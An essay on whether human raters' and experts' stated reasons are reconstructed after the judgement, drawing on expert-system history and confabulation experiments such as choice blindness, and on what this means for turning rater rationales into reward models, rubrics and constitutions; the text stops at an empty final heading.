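# Whether experts' stated reasons are made up after the judgement, and what follows for collecting norms from human raters to train AI

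## Judgements, stated reasons and how both are used to train AI

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' outputs and often ask them to explain their judgements. A stated reason, or rationale, is what a person says or writes when asked why they reached a judgement. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether such reasons describe how people reach their judgements or are put together afterwards. Engineers met the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they turned doctors' explanations into rules for medical programs. The problem matters again because AI developers now turn paid raters' explanations into training material.

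In one example from a public dataset, a user asks a chatbot to explain a topic in depth but does not name the topic. Response 1 agrees and asks which topic the user has in mind. Response 2 does the same and adds a list of promises: simple language, examples and analogies, small pieces, and a summary at the end. A rater (a person whom a company pays or asks to judge AI outputs, also called an annotator) marks Response 2 as slightly better. The rater writes that its plan is more structured and detailed, which makes it more helpful, and that its outline is clearer, which reduces confusion. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, gave this explanation to a language model, which rewrote it as general principles. Although the rater was comparing two replies to one vague request, one of these principles is a candidate instruction for every request: "Provide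 a clear and detailed plan or outline to enhance helpfulness".

A rater's choice alone fits too many explanations, so it helps to ask for the reason. In another case that Bell and colleagues discuss, a user complains of having "a flurk in my glooben". Both responses politely ask what the words mean, and the rater prefers the longer one. An outsider would probably guess that the rater wanted more detail, but the rater explained that the shorter reply seemed a little snarky and its request to rephrase "in English" seemed dismissive. Bell and colleagues accept this as the reason for the choice, and they expect such reasons to bring principles closer to the "true underlying reasoning of the human annotators". That step needs an argument, because the rater's explanation is good evidence of their reasoning only if people can report such things correctly.

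### Expert systems and the rules they needed

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying rules that its builders took from human experts. Researchers at Stanford built some of the first, including DENDRAL, which identified unknown organic molecules, and MYCIN, which diagnosed infectious diseases and advised on their treatment. An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and if–then rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to each case. In a medical system, the engine contains no medical knowledge, so someone has to write it into the knowledge base.

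No efficient mathematical procedure solved the problems that interested the builders. Specialists handled these problems with rules of thumb, so the builders needed them to state those rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a 1984 chapter from the MYCIN project, mentions that a program could learn rules from stored patient records, but the MYCIN team did not try this. Instead, a knowledge engineer obtained rules from experts and put them into the program, which was called knowledge acquisition. Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) counts knowledge acquisition among the important problems in designing these systems, and the MYCIN chapter calls it a bottleneck.

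One rule in the 1974 version of MYCIN was that an organism is probably a bacteroides if it is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut. The program prompted the user to rate the certainty of this conclusion from 1 to 10, and the user entered 9. MYCIN translated the rule into its internal notation, then back into English for approval. The knowledge engineer then reran old cases to check whether the new rule had caused problems, took any problems back to the expert, and let the expert try new cases until another problem appeared.

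The team had assumed that experts could write each rule without looking at the others. Some were uncomfortable doing this and wanted to see similar rules first, largely because they found it hard to put a number on the strength of a conclusion in isolation.

Builders of expert systems assumed that the knowledge they needed already existed and that some expert could put it into words, an assumption Stefik and Conway spelled out in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* (1982). A later review, *First generation expert systems* (1988), criticised builders because they tended to overvalue textbooks and "the ways experts themselves claim they solve problems". In 1990, Paul Compton and Bob Jansen argued from their experience maintaining a medical expert system that experts' explanations justify a conclusion and do not report how the expert reached it.

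### From preference labels to a reward model

Developers of today's chatbots can do without stated rules because they can train on the judgements themselves. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of AI responses and record which response in each pair is better. These records are called preference labels. A second model, the reward model, learns from the labels to score responses. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its responses earn high scores.

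The explainer case comes from a dataset of this kind, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five raters compared most pairs of responses. Each rater chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a free-text justification. Raters could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The researchers removed pairs whose grades differed widely or balanced out to a tie, which left 7,118 pairs.

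A reward model of the usual type is a language model with one extra layer, which turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.368, and the model's probability that the rater chooses A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. With no gap it would be 0.5, and with a gap of 3 about 0.95. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties over thousands of pairs, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

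Only the difference between two responses' scores matters. Scores of −14 and −15 give the same probability, 0.73, as any other pair one point apart, so a single score means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

This calculation does not use the rater's sentence about structured plans. The model has to learn which features go with winning, and it can learn the wrong ones. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two familiar examples, length and agreement with the user's beliefs. An auditor cannot easily tell from the labels what went wrong, because each label records a choice without the rationale behind it, as *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out. Written reasons are attractive because they seem to supply that missing rationale.

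### Constitutions, rubrics and the uses of a reason

Some developers also train AI systems to follow a constitution, which is a written list of principles. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the usual method. The model first learns from responses revised to fit excerpts of the constitution. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with feedback based on the constitution instead of human preference labels.

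A list of principles does not settle what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford and colleagues applied each of several fixed lists in two ways, by giving a language model the list and asking it to decide, and by counting how many principles favoured each response. The two methods picked the same response only 73 per cent of the time.

A rubric is narrower than a constitution and lists criteria for scoring a response to a given kind of request. For the explainer request, a rubric might give one point for asking which topic the user wants and another for sketching how the explanation will go. The distinction between rubrics and constitutions is loose. For example, *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) presents its rubrics as a step towards constitutions of bad reasoning habits, drawn automatically from data.

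A rater's reason can be used at three points in this process. The most modest use is to check that the rater took care. Raters who have to write a few sentences about two responses will find it harder to click at random, and a supervisor can read what they wrote. The supervisor might catch problems such as those in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where raters never stated which response was better in about 7.6 per cent of the justifications. In some of these, they claimed that the two were equal, although they had just recorded a preference.

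Developers can also train a model on the text of the reasons. Wang and colleagues used their 2024 data to train one kind of reward model to write a comparison like the raters' and then say which response was better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a related design, in which the reward model writes a critique of a response and bases its score on that critique. A model that writes such assessments is often called a critic, and human explanations are an obvious source of training data for it.

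Third, stated reasons are used to write rubrics and principles, as in the explainer case. Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly turned each rater comment on a single response into yes-or-no criteria. A remark that some code would be better with inline comments became the criterion "includes inline comments", with the answer "no".

### Three questions about a stated reason

A rater's reason can be assessed for causal accuracy, soundness or predictive value, and it can do well on one but poorly on another. Causal accuracy is how far the reason identifies what moved the judgement. Soundness is how far the reason, if true, supports the judgement. Predictive value is how well the reason, applied as a rule to new cases, predicts the verdicts that the same person would give.

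In the explainer case, the rater credited the structured plan, but other things could have caused the preference. Response 2 is longer and sounds more enthusiastic. It also came second, and raters in this dataset preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether stronger models had written more of the second responses or whether the order itself had swayed raters. The rater's words "helpfulness" and "clarity" may also have come from the task materials, since the form asked for a helpfulness score and the instructions listed clarity among the grounds for ranking.

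Suppose the rater preferred a reply because it was longer, but says it was because the reply gave a plan. The stated reason is then causally inaccurate, and if the rater sincerely believes it, it is a confabulation. It may still be sound, since a plan lets the user see what is coming and object to it. It may also predict the rater's later choices fairly well, because longer replies often contain more visible structure. The prediction would fail only when the rater compared a long, rambling reply with a short one that had a good plan.

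Suppose the plan really did cause the rater's preference. The next user asks for the boiling point of ethanol. One reply gives the figure, and the other begins by outlining how it will explain boiling. The same rater may well prefer the reply with the figure. The stated reason was true of the first case but doesn't work as a rule for the second, even though nobody was dishonest or confused.

A stated reason can also be accurate and predictive but still unsound. A rater who wrote "I chose it because it was longer" might be reporting the cause exactly, and an observer could use the remark to predict the rater's next ten choices. But length is a poor reason to prefer a response, and the instructions for this dataset told raters to penalise unnecessary verbosity and to prefer the shorter of two responses that were otherwise tied. By that standard, the explainer reason is also open to dispute,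 because most of what Response 2 promises would be in any decent explanation.

The phrase "post hoc justification" tends to blur these distinctions. It means a reason that someone gives after a judgement to show that the judgement is right. That reason may or may not describe what caused the judgement.

Each property needs its own test. To check causal accuracy, an experimenter has to change the supposed cause and see whether the judgement changes, for instance by swapping the order of the responses or padding the shorter one. Assessing soundness requires argument. Testing predictive value requires new cases, and the MYCIN team did this by rerunning old patients' cases and trying new ones. Their procedure could show that a rule gave wrong answers, but not whether the expert had ever thought that way.

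AI researchers, too, mostly test how well reasons predict judgements. Bell and colleagues score the principles they derive from raters' reasons by how often each one predicts the response that raters preferred. Clifford and colleagues measure a principle's coverage, the share of comparisons to which it applies, and its accuracy, the share of those in which it predicts the preferred response. Both groups pool the labels of many people, so a principle can score well without fitting the judgements of the person whose reason it came from. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that on value-laden questions people often construct a preference on the spot and would answer differently in another context. If so, a reason may predict badly because the person's judgements are unstable.

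How much it matters that a stated reason is inaccurate depends on how the reason is used. A supervisor who is checking that raters take care can accept an inaccurate reason, as long as the rater clearly read both responses. A developer who presents a constitution as an expression of what people value needs its principles to do more than predict raters' judgements, because a principle about structure might predict them well only because structure correlates with length.

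The main views in the debate can look more opposed than they are, partly because they address different questions. Compton and Jansen argue that people make their reasons for the context, so a reason is valid for the case and the comparison in which it was given, but not reliably outside them. A second view is that stated reasons are often confabulations. Its best-known evidence includes choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice and then give reasons for the option they rejected. Other researchers hold that people often do know why they judged as they did and report it accurately. A fourth view accepts that people make up many of their reasons afterwards, but holds that these reasons are still useful because other people can examine them, dispute them and hold the speaker to them.

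## The view that experts justify conclusions and do not report how they reached them

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen came to their view of experts' reasons by repairing a program that commented on thyroid tests. The program, GARVAN-ES1, added a clinical comment to the laboratory's report for the patient's general practitioner, who might not know what an unusual pattern of hormone levels meant. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes it as one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. It was maintained continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

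Compton (2013), who maintained the program, recalls in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* that its knowledge base doubled in size in four years while its accuracy rose from 96 to 99.7 per cent. But the work did not end. Menzies (1996) writes in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* that there was always "one more major insight into the domain" to add, or one more conceptual error to correct. New equipment could not explain this, because the same machine supplied the test results throughout the project.

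Individual rules grew too. Menzies prints one that the team had maintained for three years to show how simple, separate pieces of knowledge became complicated and confusing. An invented and much simplified case shows how this can happen.

Suppose a pathologist sees a high level of thyroid hormone and comments that the patient's thyroid is probably overactive. The programmer asks why, the pathologist answers that the hormone level is high, and the programmer writes a rule with that one condition. The next patient has the same level but takes hormone tablets for an underactive thyroid. The pathologist comments that the dose may be too large and gives the tablets as the reason, so the programmer adds "and the patient is not taking thyroid hormone" to the first rule. Then a pregnant patient has a high total level only because pregnancy increases the blood protein that carries the hormone, so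 the rule needs another condition. A month later, a second pregnant patient does have an overactive thyroid, and the pathologist points to the free hormone, the part not bound to protein, which is also high.

The rule is now to report an overactive thyroid if the total hormone is high, the patient is not taking thyroid hormone, and either the patient is not pregnant or the free hormone is also high. Every answer the pathologist gave was right about the patient under discussion. The first answer left out hormone tablets and pregnancy because they had no bearing on the first patient.

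### The argument of 1990

In *Knowledge in context* (1988), Compton and Jansen presented an early version of their argument as a strategy for maintaining expert systems. They presented a fuller version at a European workshop in 1989 and published it in a journal the next year. On his home page, Compton calls that article the key paper for the philosophical basis of his later work.

The argument starts from how experts behave. Richards writes that pathologists at the Garvan Institute typically looked at a case, made a recommendation, and only then, if prompted, named some features of the case to account for it.

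Compton and Jansen (1990), in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition*, hold that "experts never report on how they reach a decision" and instead justify why the decision is correct. Richards describes knowledge, on this view, as "made up to fit each context". The pathologist in the invented example makes up a reason in the sense of putting it together for the occasion, and everything in it may be true of the patient.

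Compton and Jansen add that justifications vary greatly with the context of the request. An expert needs to mention the high hormone level to a colleague who suspects that the patient is healthy, but needs to tell one who suspects an excessive dose that the patient takes no tablets. A rule made from either answer leaves out the question that prompted it, so the program applies the rule to patients whom neither colleague had in mind.

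Compton and Jansen therefore argued that builders should gather rules a few at a time, from actual cases, and keep each rule together with its context. They recommended a database of cornerstone cases, the cases that had at some stage required a change to the system. The program would interpret all of them again after every change, much as the MYCIN team reran old cases. They also outlined ripple-down rules, a method in which experts correct a system by adding exceptions without changing the old rules.

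Other builders attributed the knowledge acquisition bottleneck to experts being too busy, unwilling to share what they knew or unable to put it into words, and designed better interviews and sorting exercises to draw it out. On Compton and Jansen's account, no interview would have helped much. As Richards puts it, the difficulty comes from the nature of expertise, not from a shortcoming of the expert.

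Compton and Jansen wrote that experts' justifications are "accurate and adequate" in context, and that the difficulties arise in taking them out of it. People who remember the word "never" often miss this half of the claim. "Accurate" must mean something like that the features the expert names are really present and support the conclusion against the alternatives under discussion. It can hardly mean causally accurate, since Compton and Jansen deny that experts report the process at all. Their view of experts is much more favourable than the one psychologists have drawn from laboratory studies of confabulation.

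On this view, the rater in the explainer case, who credited Response 2 with a clearer outline, gave a fairly good justification. The outline was there, and it did set Response 2 apart from Response 1. Compton and Jansen would object to the next step, in which a language model turned the remark into an instruction for every request.

Rules can also work in practice without being right in general. Menzies cites a study by Preece and Shinghal of five expert systems in regular use, all of which contained numerous logical anomalies. The systems still worked, apparently because everyday cases never triggered the faulty parts. Menzies also cites Steve Easterbrook's objection that insisting on consistency may produce a model of the domain that does not resemble anything in the expert's mind.

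### Situated cognition

Compton took the philosophical part of the argument from situated cognition, after hearing William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's rules, give a keynote on it in 1988. Situated cognition is the view that what people know depends heavily on the situation in which they use it, and that they form much of it while acting. Most builders of expert systems assumed instead that the knowledge already existed, and that an expert looked up the right rule in memory and applied it.

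Clancey, and Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores in their writing on the philosophy of computing, thought this confused descriptions of behaviour with its causes. People use descriptions to coordinate with each other and to reflect on what they have done, but those descriptions need not be what produces their behaviour from minute to minute. A cook who followed no instructions while cooking can still write out a recipe for a guest. The recipe is useful to the guest but may be a poor guide to what went on in the cook's head.

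Winograd and Flores concluded that computers are tools for communication more than models of a mind. On that view, GARVAN-ES1's rules were a long message from pathologists to general practitioners. Clancey went further and held that the neural processes behind perception and action are "created during activity, not retrieved and rotely applied", and that people's knowledge changes as they use it. In Compton's summary, Clancey even said that "there is no knowledge in the mind". As a more everyday example, Lucy Suchman described photocopier users who kept reinterpreting what the machine was doing and acted on their latest interpretation, rather than carrying out a complete plan for making copies.

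The 1990 argument relies heavily on the theory of situated cognition, because the maintenance of GARVAN-ES1 could not by itself show that experts "never" report how they reached a conclusion. Like the MYCIN team's reruns, maintenance tested how well experts' reasons predicted conclusions, not whether those reasons had produced them. If, as situated cognition holds, the expert's head contains no rule, then an expert who states a rule cannot be reporting one they used.

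But a person can name a cause correctly without describing the mechanism. A driver who brakes and says "a child ran into the road" has reported what caused the braking, whether or not the driver's brain stores any rule about children and roads. Similarly, a pathologist could be right that the hormone level prompted the comment, even if Clancey is right about neural processes. Situated cognition gives good reason to doubt that stated rules are copies of mental ones, but much weaker reason to doubt that experts can say which features of a case influenced their judgement.

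Researchers sympathetic to the theory disagreed about how far to take it. Clancey warned against confusing the nature of human intelligence with practical advice on obtaining knowledge from experts. Menzies replied that the practical consequences were large, since engineers who expect knowledge to change with use should spend less effort on libraries of old knowledge and more on revising what they have. He accepted that written knowledge depends on context and keeps changing, which he called weak situated cognition, but rejected the strong version, on which AI should give up symbolic descriptions entirely. In *Knowledge maintenance*, Menzies (1999) quotes Agnew, Ford and Hayes's moderate description of expert knowledge as "highly functional but fallible". The debate soon faded at the field's workshops. Two decades after it began, Compton, Kang and colleagues judged in *Situated cognition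 in the semantic web era* that the debate had made little difference to the technical development of AI systems.

### Why the rules kept needing repair

Simpler reasons could explain GARVAN-ES1's continual maintenance. Experts forget exceptions. A pathologist who has known for years about patients on hormone tablets may not think of them while explaining a comment on another patient. Other exceptions are so rare that nobody in the laboratory has seen one before. In both cases the rule needs revising, even though the expert may have reported the original reasoning accurately.

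The accuracy figures fit these explanations. Doubling the knowledge base raised accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, as one would expect if a few rules cover the common patterns and a great many cover the rare ones. The earlier rules had already got 96 per cent of reports right, which would be surprising if experts' reasons were worthless outside the cases that prompted them. But that figure somewhat overstates the rules' value. Richards notes that the most common conclusion in pathology is that nothing is abnormal, so a program can get many reports right without using a pathologist's reasons.

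Experts' reasons can also vary without being made up. Suppose the pathologist noticed both the high hormone level and the absence of tablets before commenting. The pathologist mentions the hormone level when asked why the patient is not healthy, and the absence of tablets when asked why the dose is not to blame. Both answers are true reports of part of what led to the comment. When there are several causes, people routinely mention the one the questioner seems to be missing.

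Menzies proposed testing weak situated cognition by tracking how a rule base grows. If using knowledge did not change it, maintenance in an unchanging domain should end once the rules were correct. Linear growth would therefore support the view, and growth that levelled off would count against it. He plotted the size of GARVAN-ES1's knowledge base over time and found that a straight line and a logarithmic curve were both consistent with the data. The system went out of service before it had produced enough data to tell them apart. Menzies added that even if the curve was logarithmic, growth was levelling off so slowly that the rules might take years to become correct.

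He hoped for a better answer from PEIRS, a much larger successor. Its users already expected an expert to review the program's comments and change some of the rules every day, so they had budgeted permanently for maintenance. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2011), in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, later analysed years of activity logs from a company that sells such systems and found that experts there, too, went on adding knowledge throughout. They assumed that the experts did so because changes were needed, and that the ease of making changes encouraged them. The logs do not show what created the need, and a laboratory also has to write new rules when it introduces a new test or wants its comments worded differently.

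A longer run of data would not have settled the question anyway, because rare cases alone can produce a line that looks straight. Suppose that a laboratory's patients include 1,000 kinds of exception, that each kind turns up on average once in 100,000 reports, and that each needs one rule. All the exceptions together make up only 1 per cent of reports. The expected number of kinds that the laboratory has met after n reports is approximately

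1,000 × (1 − exp(−n/100,000))

This gives 95 rules after 10,000 reports, 181 after 20,000 and 259 after 30,000. On a graph like GARVAN-ES1's, with real data scattered around the curve, few people would see it bend. After 100,000 reports the laboratory has met 632 kinds and the slowdown is obvious. The list of exceptions was fixed from the start, and no expert in this example constructed any of it.

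A rule base that levelled off would not refute Compton and Jansen either. Even if experts made up a new justification for every case, the rule base would stop growing once it had a rule for each kind of case the laboratory regularly handles. Menzies's test can help show whether a body of rules can ever be complete, but not whether experts' reasons are made up afterwards or are honest but incomplete.

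Some of the evidence Menzies offers for situated cognition strengthens the plainer explanation. Catlett ran C4.5, a program that learns decision trees from labelled examples, on eleven problems. A decision tree sorts cases through a branching series of tests, much as a set of rules does. Catlett trained the program on all the examples and on a random half of them. Training on the full set gave more accurate trees every time, with an average reduction in error of 0.97 per cent, but those trees were on average 53 per cent larger. Menzies takes this as a sign that experience can always reorganise a description of knowledge. But C4.5 learned without any expert justifying conclusions to it, and its trees still grew a great deal for a small gain in accuracy, as GARVAN-ES1's rules did.

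### Reuse, and the geologists who reviewed their own rules

Menzies cites two studies that suggest knowledge does not depend entirely on its context, because builders benefited from reusing it in new applications. Runkel reported extensive word-for-word reuse with a toolkit of problem-solving strategies. Marques and colleagues studied nine applications built with a set of thirteen ready-made mechanisms, such as "classify", "select" and "schedule". Development took between 1 and 17 days with these mechanisms and between 63 and 250 days without them.

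Menzies did not find either study convincing. Runkel had not reported how long the work took, so the reuse may not have saved any time, and Marques and colleagues had poor control over what the developers produced. The studies are also difficult to use against Compton and Jansen, because the developers reused general procedures for scheduling or classifying things. A developer can reuse a classification procedure in another program without learning whether a pathologist's reason for one comment holds for the next patient.

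As opposing evidence, Menzies cites an experiment by Corbridge and colleagues, who gave people transcripts of a doctor interviewing a patient and asked them to extract medical knowledge. The transcripts contained 304 fragments of knowledge and covered 20 respiratory disorders. Some participants received a well-developed general model of diagnosis, and others received a model so vague that it should have been useless. The two groups did not differ significantly. This counts against the usefulness of one well-developed model for one task, but it does not show that knowledge never transfers.

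A study of geologists by Mildred Shaw bears more directly on whether experts' stated reasons hold up later. Several experts built knowledge bases for the same domain and, twelve weeks later, reviewed their own and each other's. According to Menzies, they did not fully understand or fully agree with their own knowledge bases. One expert understood only three-fifths of hers. She understood 31.2 per cent of a colleague's and agreed with 8.3 per cent of the colleague's. Menzies chose these figures as illustrations, not as averages for the group.

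The self-review is more telling. Two geologists may disagree because they learned different things, but this expert was reading what she herself had written three months earlier, about a subject that had presumably not changed much since. Some of it no longer made sense to her. Compton and Jansen would say that she had lost the context. She may also have forgotten what she meant by her abbreviations and labels, or have learned something since and changed her mind.

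The figures also concern descriptions, not judgements. Two geologists who reject each other's rules might still give the same verdict on most rocks, and an expert who is puzzled by her old rules might classify every sample as she did before. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the experts the same samples twice and compare their verdicts as well as their rules. If the verdicts stayed the same while the rules changed, Compton and Jansen would have much better evidence than they got from GARVAN-ES1.

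### What experts can do reliably

By 2013 Compton thought that situated cognition had mostly come across as a list of things people cannot do, and that it was more useful to say what they can do. He still held that people never explain how they reach a conclusion, but added that they can and do tell concrete situations apart. Compton and Kang (2021) combine these claims in *Ripple-Down Rules*, saying that people justify a conclusion by "differentiating between cases in a context".

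The idea has a precedent in George Kelly's personal construct psychology of the 1950s, which Shaw and Brian Gaines had brought into knowledge acquisition. In Kelly's central technique, a person chooses three things from the domain and says how two of them are alike and different from the third. A geologist might choose three rocks. This question is much easier to answer than "how do you classify rocks?", and the answer describes three specific rocks.

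This version of the claim is easier to defend than the one from 1990. The pathologist only has to name a difference between two patients that justifies different comments. Anyone can check the two records for that difference, and other pathologists can say whether it matters, so nobody has to establish what the pathologist was thinking. The drawback is that each answer applies to very few cases. "This patient takes hormone tablets and that one does not" separates two patients, but a third may differ from both in a way that the comparison did not bring up.

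Raters who explain a preference label are already answering the kind of question that Compton thinks people can handle. But the differences between the two responses limit how much a rater's reason can show. In the explainer case, the responses differed in length and tone as well as structure, so one comparison could not show whether structure would have been enough by itself.

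## The case that people misreport why they judged

A driver who says he braked because a child was in the road is probably right. But a passenger would give the same reason, and so would someone who only heard about it later. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that such answers come from common knowledge, not from looking inward. On their account, the driver judges that a child in the road is a plausible reason to brake, just as the passenger does. This gives the right answer when the real cause is obvious, but when the cause is something nobody would think of, people sincerely give a false reason.

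Nisbett and Wilson went further than Compton and Jansen's doubts about experts, questioning whether people have any special way of telling which features of a case influenced them.

They accepted that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan, and that they know their own past. But on this view, people lack access to how one thing caused another. A guest who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then used private knowledge only to check that his worst enemies were absent.

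### Stockings and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by, in a supposed consumer survey, which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and most looked worried by the question. The researchers also found a position effect in another survey, where 378 people judged four different nightgowns.

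The experiment shows that position affected the group's choices, but not which people it affected, because about a quarter would have picked the right-most pair anyway. Some people may have reported part of the truth. If the last pair looked sheerer because it came last, then "it looked sheerer" is a real reason for the choice, although it leaves out the effect of position. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the factors they studied were often only part of the cause, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

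Sheerness would also be a sound reason to prefer one pair of stockings if the pairs differed in it, and the same shoppers might reliably choose the sheerer pair from a table of different ones. The pairs in the experiment were equally sheer, so the results provide little evidence about how well shoppers' stated reasons predict their choices when the pairs do differ.

People also said they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib did not detectably change the passage's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said it had added to the impact. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly.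 Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, which was the same in both, and said the accent had made them like him less. The experiment showed that they disliked the accent because they disliked him.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at picking them, because their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

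Their main evidence that people infer their own reasons comes from an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five things independently: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether it said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how much each of the five things had influenced each rating. The researchers could calculate the actual influences by comparing the ratings of women who had read different versions.

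A separate group of observers never saw a file. They only predicted how knowing something about a person, such as that the person was attractive, would affect how much they liked that person.

The participants' reports about their ratings of intelligence were almost perfect, with a correlation of 0.94 between the reported and actual influences (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). But the observers' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the participants' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers were no better. The two groups agreed closely with each other whether or not their answers were accurate, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99.

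Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge. A correct report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer would guess from a general description of the situation. The rater in the explainer case, who credited a clear outline, might be right about the cause and still fail this test, because most people would guess that a clear outline makes a reply more attractive.

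The correlations are less conclusive than they look. Each compares group averages for only five influences, so it could miss a reader who particularly disliked clumsiness and knew it. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes (1981)* also argues that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted, and that the comparison with observers is confounded.

### Choice blindness

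An experimenter needs to know something about a person's choice that the person does not in order to show that their reason for it is false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues did this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). The experimenter holds up photographs of two women, each with a card showing the other woman hidden behind it, and asks which woman is more attractive. After the participant points to one, the experimenter lowers both photographs and slides the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the chosen photograph with a sleeve. The participant picks up the card, which shows the rejected face, and explains the choice.

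Each of 120 participants judged 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of them. The researchers excluded two people who had seen through the trick, which left 354 swaps to analyse. Participants noticed only 46 of these, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including every swap they picked out after the researchers explained the trick, the figure was at most 26 per cent. People noticed somewhat more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but no more often when the two faces were less alike. Among those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a swap.

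Independent judges found people's explanations for the swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations for faces they had really chosen. Some explanations fitted only the swapped face, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde woman. A few fitted only the original face, such as a remark that the woman was smiling when the one in the picture looked solemn. Many, such as a remark that she had a nice face, could have applied to either.

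The remark about dark hair cannot describe what caused the choice, so Johansson and colleagues showed that particular individuals had confabulated, which the stockings experiment could not do. They also suggest, more radically, that if people explain real and false choices in the same way, they may make up their reasons in both cases, and we would then need evidence before accepting a report as accurate.

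But a true report and an invented one can be equally long and confident. The trick also misleads people about *what* they chose before they start explaining *why*. Someone who looks at the card and infers that they must have liked the hair is reasoning sensibly from false evidence. Without the swap, the same reasoning might have led to the real cause.

Choice blindness experiments hardly test whether people's reasons are sound, since dark hair is as good a reason as any for finding a face attractive. Whether those reasons predict later choices is more complicated. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in such experiments may come to like the rejected option more after receiving it as their choice. A reason that was false of the first choice could then predict the next one, because the person's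 preference had changed to match.

The failure to notice is fairly well replicated. Before the card experiment, Johansson and colleagues had found it in three computer studies, where participants detected 19 per cent of swaps between abstract patterns, 32 per cent between women's faces and 37 per cent between men's. Eye-tracking in the last study showed that people had looked at the pictures before and after choosing. The same laboratory later extended the method to tastes and smells. Taya and colleagues, in Singapore, describe choice blindness as replicated in a variety of domains.

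### Arguing for the opposite moral view

People might confabulate about strangers' faces because they hardly care which one they chose. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

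Some of the statements on the survey's first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and came off the page, uncovering reversed versions of the same statements. For instance, "forbidden" had become "permitted", but the rating beside the statement had stayed the same. The experimenter then asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings. Before they explained each rating, the experimenter restated the opinion as a question, such as "so you do agree that...?", to prevent misunderstanding.

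Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, usually saying that they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Judges who did not know the original ratings read transcripts of the explanations, and in their unanimous view 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

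People were more likely to notice that a rating had been reversed if it was a strong one, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral views in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else. Politically active people noticed more, but only on the current issues.

An argument for permitting surveillance cannot be why someone has just said that it should be forbidden, so these reasons did not produce the original answers. Many were still coherent, and some may have been sound. Reasonable people can make a decent case for either side, and the experiment suggests that one person can make both within a few minutes. A good argument is therefore weak evidence that the speaker held the view before being asked to defend it.

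As with the faces, participants' first mistake was about what they had said. A person who trusts the form in their hand will assume the rating is right and try to remember, or work out, what they meant by it. Hall and colleagues did not ask people to rate new cases afterwards, so nobody knows whether the original rating or the argument for its opposite would have predicted their later verdicts better. Paid raters who have just compared two AI responses closely also may not miss a swapped label as often.

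Hall and colleagues see support here for theories that people reach moral judgements by intuition and find reasons later. But they also point out a difficulty. If people have strong gut feelings about moral questions, the reversed statement should have felt wrong, and often it didn't.

### Intuition first, reasons second

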